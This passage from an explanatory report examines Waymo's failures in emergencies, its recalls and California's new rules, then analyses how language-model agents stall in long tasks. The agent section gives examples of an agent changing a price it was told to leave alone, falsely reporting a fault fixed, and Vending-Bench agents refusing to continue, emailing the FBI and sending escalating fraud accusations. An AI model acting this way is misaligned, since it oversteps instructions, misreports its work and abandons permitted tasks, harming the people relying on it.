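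In its January filing, Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The engineering professor Missy Cummings had told Axios in December that it was not an edge case, because "California loses power all the time". Both have a point, since dark signals are common but it is unusual for hundreds of driverless cars to meet them for hours. Still, Waymo chose the size of its fleet and could have tested how its advisers would cope with many requests at once.

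Koopman recommends mock disaster drills that include city officials. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to let cities see where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. That is hard to accept when an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A fix for dark traffic lights also does not replace a plan that covers an earthquake.

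### Sending somebody to the car

When a car can't use advice, Waymo can send its own roadside crew or a local towing company. Waymo told KQED that crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars during the blackout and first responders had moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars.

Much of this work is simpler than rescuing a car from a dark junction. A Waymo won't drive if a passenger leaves a door slightly open, and it can't close the door itself. Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* describes tow-truck operators who get about $22 to $24 for shutting a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. One operator in Los Angeles sometimes spends up to an hour looking for the car. Waymo has also worked with the delivery company DoorDash to find people to close doors, and it is testing vehicles whose sliding doors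 close automatically.

These arrangements suit scattered breakdowns. During the blackout, a towing manager in San Francisco turned down Waymo's jobs because they paid less than the $250 he usually charged for such a car. The same power cut stopped cars, overwhelmed advisers and the emergency line, disrupted Waymo's depots and caused a surge in demand for tow trucks. Each backup might have worked if the others had not been under strain at the same time.

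Police officers and firefighters sometimes move stuck robotaxis themselves. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six such cases by March 2026. In August 2025, the highway patrol turned traffic around on Interstate 280 in Redwood City because of a fire. A remote adviser was unable to help one Waymo car. A Waymo employee said the car was "not able to turn around" and asked for an officer to drive it. An officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

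Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors in March 2026 that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. The company did not want this to become the default and preferred its cars to drive themselves out of the way whenever possible, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

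Waymo also said it had trained more than 30,000 first responders worldwide. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that training firefighters to move the cars still leaves them with the job. The training saves time at the scene, but it doesn't replace a company crew. Waymo has declined to say how often its crews go out, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has enough of them.

### The Austin shooting

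The first emergency call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, came in at 1.58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The shooting left four people dead, including the gunman, and injured 15. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo picking up a passenger nearby stopped midway through a U-turn, sideways across the street and in front of an ambulance.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of what followed. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He was in the driver's seat about 30 seconds later and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes. The ambulance had already found another route, and officials later said the blockage hadn't affected patient care.

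A second blockage lasted longer. Firefighters had cleared a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos lined up at a junction with ambulances behind them, according to testimony reported by the Austin Chronicle. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, over several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff.

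William White, an Austin police lieutenant, testified that driverless cars had struggled with people directing traffic since July 2023 and obeyed signals more reliably than they obeyed officers. A system that learned "obey the signal" as a general rule would fail in this way. Advice worked in this case, but only because people at the scene noticed the problem and asked for help.

Austin also expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. City officials said that on the night of the shooting, the zone Waymo's cars avoided was much smaller and took effect too slowly. Waymo said it had answered all the officials' questions and given them an account of the lessons it had learned. Because that account is confidential, the public can't check whether Waymo has fixed the cause.

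*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies. *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (AutoSpies, 2026) reports that on 14 September an empty Waymo in Austin got into a standoff with a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway.

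### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

At San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). As the crowds left, driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses behind them.

The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Waymo blamed severe congestion, the crowds and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove away when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while waiting, and crews had to tow them.

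Faster advice would have done little for a car with no free road in any direction. Waymo could have helped more by keeping cars out of the area or sending them away before the show ended. Waiting also did harm, because a car that runs out of battery while waiting can't move even after the road clears.

Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that if the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with large events before deploying them. Waymo pointed out that it had successfully served other big events, including the football World Cup. Those successes show that a crowd alone needn't cause gridlock, but not how the fleet copes with unplanned road closures.

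### California's emergency rules

New California requirements for emergencies and traffic violations took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. They stem from a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) turned into detailed regulations.

Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a remote operator. The time limit should be fairly easy to meet. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls during the blackout, an average of about one every ten minutes, so a few people who handled nothing else could probably have answered nearly all of them in time. But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters get through to them.

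Emergency officials can also create an electronic exclusion zone by sending companies an "emergency geofencing message". A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the bill summary published by Plural Policy. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* also requires the company to issue a direction, which a car stuck in traffic may be unable to follow. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* overstates the requirement, reporting that companies must clear their vehicles from the zone within two minutes.

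An exclusion zone therefore works best for cars that haven't arrived yet. On the night of the blackout, San Francisco sent companies two messages to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, the first at 5.32 p.m. By 5.43 p.m. dispatchers were asking Waymo to remove a car that was blocking the avenue. If the messages had been binding, they might have kept the car away, or they might have reached it when it was already waiting for an adviser.

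A separate proposal, Senate Bill 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, but no single ratio suits every situation. In the queue example, one adviser for every 21 cars is enough when each car requests help every ten minutes, but one for every seven is needed when each requests help every three minutes. A company that always staffed for the second case would leave most of its advisers idle on ordinary days. Rules requiring tests of how quickly a company can bring in extra staff, or of how its cars behave when no adviser is free, would address the blackout more directly.

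Police can now also issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Ordinary tickets must go to a licensed person, so officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 had nobody to cite. The company must give the DMV details within 72 hours, or 24 in a serious case. The DMV can then limit where, how fast and in what conditions the fleet drives, or suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

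These notices can reveal silent errors, because an officer may see a violation that the car's software never detected. Koopman doubts that fines would mean much to a large company. He told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that "the point is what happens" after a citation. The DMV can do far more than fine a company. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

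## How a fleet learns from its failures, and why some failures return

A company with thousands of identical cars can use one car's mistake to fix all of them, but Waymo's record with such fixes is mixed. Its cars kept passing school buses after a software fix, and kept entering closed freeway lanes after several rounds of changes.

### The repair loop

The loop starts when the company learns of an incident, and it often learns of a silent error because somebody outside the company saw it. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymos around its buses, while Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to a Reuters report. The difference may be due more to cameras than to driving. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta an observer had to see the violation happen.

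Engineers then search the fleet's logs for similar cases, to measure the problem and to collect examples for training and testing. This is fairly easy if the software recognised the hazard, because they can search for its label, such as a school bus with its stop arm out. If the software missed the hazard, there is no label to search for. For closed lanes, engineers could instead compare the cars' routes with the highway authority's list of closures, or run a slower, more accurate model over the recorded images.

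Engineers can fix a failure by rewriting a rule, retraining a network on the new examples, or narrowing the operating domain so that cars avoid the situation. Narrowing the domain is the quickest option and can take less than a day, but it only keeps cars out of places and conditions that somebody has identified as risky.

Engineers can then test the new software by replaying the incident in simulation, varying it with generated scenes, and rerunning many unrelated scenes to check that nothing else has got worse. Waymo's chief safety officer has described the approvals that an update needs, but the company's recall reports contain little about the tests behind those approvals. The report on school buses mentions only "successful validation". Waymo then releases the software in stages, which limits the damage if the new version has a fault of its own but leaves the remaining cars with the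 old fault for longer.

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to file a recall with NHTSA. Waymo owns its fleet, so no customer has to take a car in for repair, and the company may have finished the repair before it files. The number of recalled vehicles includes every car with the affected software, not just those that made the mistake.

| Subject of the recall | Vehicles | Date filed | Software repair completed |
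|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 10 December 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 6 May 2026 | Still in development when filed |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | 17 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | Still in development when filed |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 |

The figure of 4,488, from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, is Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

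### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta had stopped to let children off when a driverless Waymo approached its right side from a side street. The Waymo stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended crossing arm and stop arm. NHTSA learned of the case from the news media and opened a federal inquiry on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

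Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

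The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying still for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

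The repair took eight weeks from the first known case, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. That is fast for a change to several thousand cars, but testing should ideally have caught the fault before release. Waymo hasn't explained why its tests missed it. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement, because the harm arose only when the new predictions were combined with an old rule about blocking buses.

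A trial on part of the fleet could easily have missed it too. The fleet received twelve citations in about 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November, or one per 1.5 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had tried the release for four weeks, those cars would have driven 0.8 million miles, with a 59% chance of getting no citation. Engineers therefore need to simulate a large number of encounters with buses, and repeat the simulations for every release.

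Koopman asked whether this behaviour was old, in which case Waymo should have noticed it earlier, or new, in which case miles driven with earlier software had not predicted it. According to Waymo, it was new. Waymo's crash rate has stayed low through many releases, so its past mileage is evidence about crashes in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the cars will follow a rule that rarely applies, because one release can make them break it without affecting the crash rate.

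The incidents continued after the repair. According to the NTSB, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus on 12 January 2026 after a remote adviser gave it a wrong answer, and two days later the school district reported another case, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Another incident followed in March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025.

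The fleet drove far more after the repair, so most of the incidents could have come after it even if the repair worked fairly well. If Waymo averaged 4 million miles a week over the following year, it drove about 150 million miles during school terms, compared with 18 million while the fault was widespread. At those mileages, a repair that prevented 88% of the errors per mile would have left as many incidents after it as before, and if the repair did nothing, about 89% of all incidents would have come after it. NHTSA hasn't published the incident counts needed to tell a fairly good repair from a useless one.

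The repair was too narrow for the case of 12 January. That car stayed stopped until the adviser answered "No", so a change to the rule about blocking buses couldn't have helped. The causes of the other later incidents are not public, and one purpose of the query is to find them.

Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Schools were on summer holiday for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. But the city's buses carry cameras, so several months of term without a citation is reasonable evidence that the later changes helped.

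Koopman also criticises what Waymo did while the repair was unproven. Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He suggests it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers illegally pass buses, and the company maintained that its cars were better. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim is easy to check without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. But pausing service for a few hours on school days would have prevented further violations in Austin whichever claim was right, though Waymo would have lost rides.

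### Flooded roads

In the flood case, Waymo did restrict its cars at once. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going.

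The software detected the hazard but chose the wrong response. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, and stopping on a fast road can also be dangerous, so the planner has to determine whether the water is passable. Cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface more easily than its depth. A detailed map might help. If the surface is 40 centimetres above the mapped low point of the road, the software can infer that the water is 40 centimetres deep there.

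Waymo changed the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It decided on a recall four days later. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

The temporary limits may not have been enough. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction may have been too narrow, since it covered only faster roads, or the weather controls may have missed some floods on those roads. CBS News does not date the individual incidents or describe the roads, so either is possible. Pausing service across a whole region is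 much blunter, but it doesn't require predicting which street will flood.

### Freeway work zones

The work-zone failures are the clearest example of failures that returned. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, lists the first 13 entries into closed areas.

Six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones on Phoenix freeways, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones from the lane beside them. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

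Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It didn't say how many cars each problem affected. The first failure is a silent error. The second could happen even if a car has detected the cones, if its planner assigns a larger penalty to staying behind a hazard than to crossing the line of cones.

The April changes look too narrow. They dealt with planned closures that cars reached by ramp, but in May the cars got in through a gap in the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found the underlying causes. Its safety board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

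The first version of the recall report described the remedy only in general terms. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo told NHTSA that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down is a useful fallback because the car can do it before the software has confirmed a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car already inside a work zone. It started installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

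Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the failure recurred in the autumn, with 11 entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October. On 6 November Waymo narrowed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off areas on 9 November.

Reports give different dates for the Route 101 incursion. Potter puts it on 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which fits 9 November. There may have been one group of three cars or two such groups. By Infobae's dates, the narrower domain failed within three days. Such a limit depends on knowing where the closures are, and Waymo's information may have been incomplete.

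California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents followed a previous restriction and Waymo's corrective action in May. The following week Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed the second freeway recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day. Waymo said the recall concerned unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it.

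Greater exposure is a weaker explanation here than for school buses. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the roughly seven weeks from 1 October until the national pause, so the daily rate fell by about a third. If the June repair had prevented nine entries in ten, the cars would have had to encounter nearly seven times as many closures a day in the autumn as in the spring for the rate to fall by only a third. Waymo did add freeway service in Miami in May and Austin in September, but its fleet grew by only about a sixth between the two recalls.

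The comparison is rough because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars pass, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Infobae's count also begins on 1 October, so it doesn't show whether the repair worked over the summer. If it did, a later release might have undone it, or the cars might have met a different type of closure in the autumn. Otherwise, the June tests probably lacked the kinds of closure that the cars later met. Outsiders can't tell which happened until Waymo explains what caused the autumn entries.

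The entries came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 known entries happening on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so several in a row can enter a closure that the software misunderstands. If each cluster was at a single closure, Waymo could have prevented up to 12 of the entries by warning the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car went in. A warning would be much faster than a software release, but Waymo would need a way to detect the first car's error within minutes.

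### Waymo's reply

Waymo emphasised that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if the true chance of a collision were 24% per entry, 11 entries would pass without one about 5% of the time. The clusters weaken the evidence further, since several cars may have driven through the same stretch in the same conditions. The DMV was concerned that construction workers and their equipment were in these zones. A worker who believes a lane is closed may step into it without looking.

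Waymo also points to its low crash rates. A Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crashes per million miles are falling, even though crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. For example, if mileage quadrupled and the crash rate fell by a quarter, the number of crashes would triple. A falling rate doesn't show whether the cars can recognise and avoid a work zone, which is what the DMV is asking.

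The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By the rule of three, its cars would have to encounter about 300 closures without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 100. Those closures would also have to include cones, signs and barriers in as many arrangements as the fleet will meet, or the test would have the same weakness as the earlier repairs.

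### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction. According to The Straits Times, the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car apparently set off when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its software on 6 November.

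As in the original school bus fault, the car stopped correctly and then moved too soon. Developers could program it to stay put until it sees a clear signal to go, rather than only while it sees a reason to stop. But an officer may walk away without giving that signal, and the car would then be stuck. If the car waited for a set time and then asked a remote adviser, it might avoid both problems, provided the adviser can tell what has happened.

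According to Potter, a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280 the day the update was completed. It isn't clear that either November recall covers this. Waymo said one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned junctions, and a traffic break is neither. However, the DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars respond properly to emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways.

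In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and lists other situations that could cause trouble, such as an officer directing a car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. He expects companies to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall". This can work if each repair also covers related cases. The changes Waymo made for ramp closures in April did not prevent its cars from entering between cones in May, which suggests that its repairs have sometimes generalised poorly.

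### What disengagement reports can show

A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes control of a test car because of a technical failure or another concern. California has required companies with testing permits to report these events every year since 2014. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the latest reports, which cover more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025.

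The reports record where and in what conditions safety drivers took over, which can help identify the situations a system handles poorly. They can also capture silent errors, because the person at the wheel may notice a closed lane that the software has classified as open.

Disengagement reports are a poor way to compare companies, and the DMV states that they are not designed for this. Suppose one company tests on quiet streets and has a disengagement every 20,000 miles, while another tests in work zones and has one every 2,000. The second company's software may be better. Its safety drivers may also have instructions to take over at the first sign of doubt, which would make the tests safer but increase the number of disengagements. A company could improve its figures by choosing easier roads.

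The reports also leave out most of what happens once a service opens. Companies don't have to report disengagements that happen under a deployment permit, or during testing in simulation or outside California. None of the school bus, flood or work-zone incidents involving driverless Waymos would appear as a disengagement, because there was no safety driver to take over.

In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing these reports with other measures. Companies would report miles driven, crashes, system failures, police notices of traffic violations, and immobilised driverless cars. During testing, they would also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking would count as hard if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

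These measures would be more useful for services already carrying passengers. The count of immobilised cars would include many of the stops in the San Francisco blackout, and the mileage would let outsiders calculate rates. But a car that drives smoothly through a line of cones doesn't brake hard, become immobilised or register a system failure. Unless it crashes, it would appear in these statistics only if a police officer saw it and issued a notice.

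## How software agents get stuck in long tasks

A software agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Companies use them to write programs, search the web and operate desktop software. Like a driverless car, an agent works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it reads next.

### The agent loop and five ways it stalls

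Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why customers can't pay on the shop's website, and to fix the problem without changing any prices. The model starts with its context, which is all the text it can currently read. At first, this is the request and a list of tools. The model writes a command to run a test purchase. An ordinary program called a harness runs the command and adds the result, "payment refused", to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes another command. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

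The context has a maximum length, so in a long task the harness has to drop or summarise the oldest text. Many agents also keep notes in a file. After several hundred steps, an agent may be working mainly from its own account of what happened.

| How the agent stalls | Shop example | What a simple check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action | It runs the same test purchase 40 times and changes nothing | Identical commands |
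| Alternating between two actions | It turns a setting on, which breaks the login page, then off, which breaks payment, then on again | A cycle of two commands |
| Acting on a false belief | It writes in its notes that the bank's server is down, and spends hours looking for another bank | Varied commands that look like progress |
| Losing track of the goal | The instruction about prices drops out of its context, and it cuts a price to make a test purchase succeed | Varied commands that look like progress |
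| Declaring success too early | It reports the fault as repaired after testing a card that had always worked | A finished task |

A program can detect when an agent is repeating a command or alternating between commands by comparing its recent commands, just as a timer can detect a stopped car. An agent that declares success too early gives no sign of the error, because it stops working without asking for help.

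*Sentry* (2026) describes other forms, including planning stalls, in which an agent keeps writing plans without taking a useful action, and cases where an agent keeps gathering information when it already has enough. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists premature termination and also missed termination, in which an agent fails by carrying on for too long.

### False beliefs in Pokémon

Some of the best-documented cases come from *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, games from the 1990s in which the player navigates caves and mazes and wins eight badges. In February 2025, David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic created a live stream of the company's Claude models playing the game, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*. Other developers set up similar streams for OpenAI's and Google's models. qingze explains in *I replicated the vision only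 Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that in the starter version Hershey published, Claude receives a screenshot and a text description of the game's state.

In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey described how Claude would make a guess and then act on it for hours. In one run, Claude couldn't find its way out of a cave called Mt. Moon, so it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which returns the player to a Pokémon Center. It then wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave and deleted its notes, which it would need when it went back in.

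Google found similar problems. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an original Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea or trying to give it to a thirsty guard. The original games have no tea, but in the remakes, *Pokémon FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the player has to bring it to the guard. The model had probably learned about the tea from text about the remakes.

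The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that has spread to many parts of the context, such as the goal list and progress summary. This helps explain why the errors last so long. If the agent corrects the summary but not the goals, it still plans its next step around a goal that requires the tea. *On getting unstuck* attributes much of Claude's trouble to the same habit of writing down guesses and treating them as facts.

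Newer models get unstuck more often, though not always quickly. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was better than earlier versions at noticing loops but still spent weeks at some obstacles. After 48,000 steps it was stuck in an office building called Silph Co. It later won all eight badges, and at 230,000 steps it was stuck on a puzzle with boulders. Claude repeatedly stumbled on a solution after viewers had decided the run was hopeless.

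Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokemon more than a year after the stream began. Hershey's team had also changed the harness. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes a zoom tool, which Claude rarely used where it mattered most, and a quicker way to run from battles, which saved space in the context. Anthropic has since shown a run in which Claude Fable 5 played from the screen images alone, which suggests that newer models need less help.

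Changes like these make it hard to compare models. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for its earlier model o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. But the harnesses for other companies' models give much more help than Claude's. Each result also comes from only one or a few runs, because a full game is long and expensive. The streams are therefore good evidence of how agents get stuck, but not of how often it happens.

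AI models other than language models can also get stuck in loops. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) reports that Jev, which picks each action from a list of choices, tried a shut entrance 53 times and used one ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Jev finished the game in under a week, but Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

### Vending-Bench and the misread delivery

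*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simple business for a long time. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It orders goods from suppliers by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the task once for comparison.

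| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | Sales continued for all 67 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the person on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The person had only one result, which doesn't show how much human scores vary, though they thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many attempts they made.

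Most failures began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A supplier confirmed the order by email and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods sometimes came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later, but it usually started solving a different problem that didn't exist.

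In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent made a mistake about a delivery and announced that it was closing the business. When a $2 fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime and then refused to continue. An o3-mini agent made the same mistake about a delivery. It later began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of calling the tools, and made no valid tool call for about 1,300 messages. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its stock once, too early, then accused the supplier of fraud in daily emails whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

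A few agents recovered. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had given up, but hundreds of messages later it looked again at the date on an old email and worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them. It then went back to selling.

A full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The agents could read only the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of their record, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, though a sample that small can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. Better evidence is that GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a smaller one.

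Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini without the daily fee. Sales didn't increase, because the agent got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' simulated car covered less distance without a reward for progress.

These results come from early 2025 models and are a poor guide to today's failure rates. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an "Arena" version in which several agents, each running one machine, compete with each other.

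### Errors that breed errors

Even without a false belief, small mistakes can ruin a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is therefore

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

*H* is 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps when *p* = 0.999, so raising *p* by 0.9 percentage points makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

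Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can mean large gains on long tasks. But they also found that *p* doesn't stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

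The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns wrong, but accuracy still fell as the task went on. Two plausible causes were that the context was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own errors.

To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of these were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 had to come from the length of the context. Any further drop when they added wrong answers at the same length had to come from the errors. They found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at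 turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

A likely explanation is that language models learn to produce the most plausible continuation of a text, and after a list of wrong sums, that is another wrong sum. The *T*²*ε* bound for copied driving policies also allows for errors to grow this way, with one mistake making the next more likely.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not show the effect in this test. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to complete the task rather than continue the pattern.

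But reasoning doesn't protect an agent from every error in its context. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, still spent hours looking for the tea. A model adding numbers can largely ignore its past answers, but an agent halfway through a game has to rely on its notes to know where it has been.

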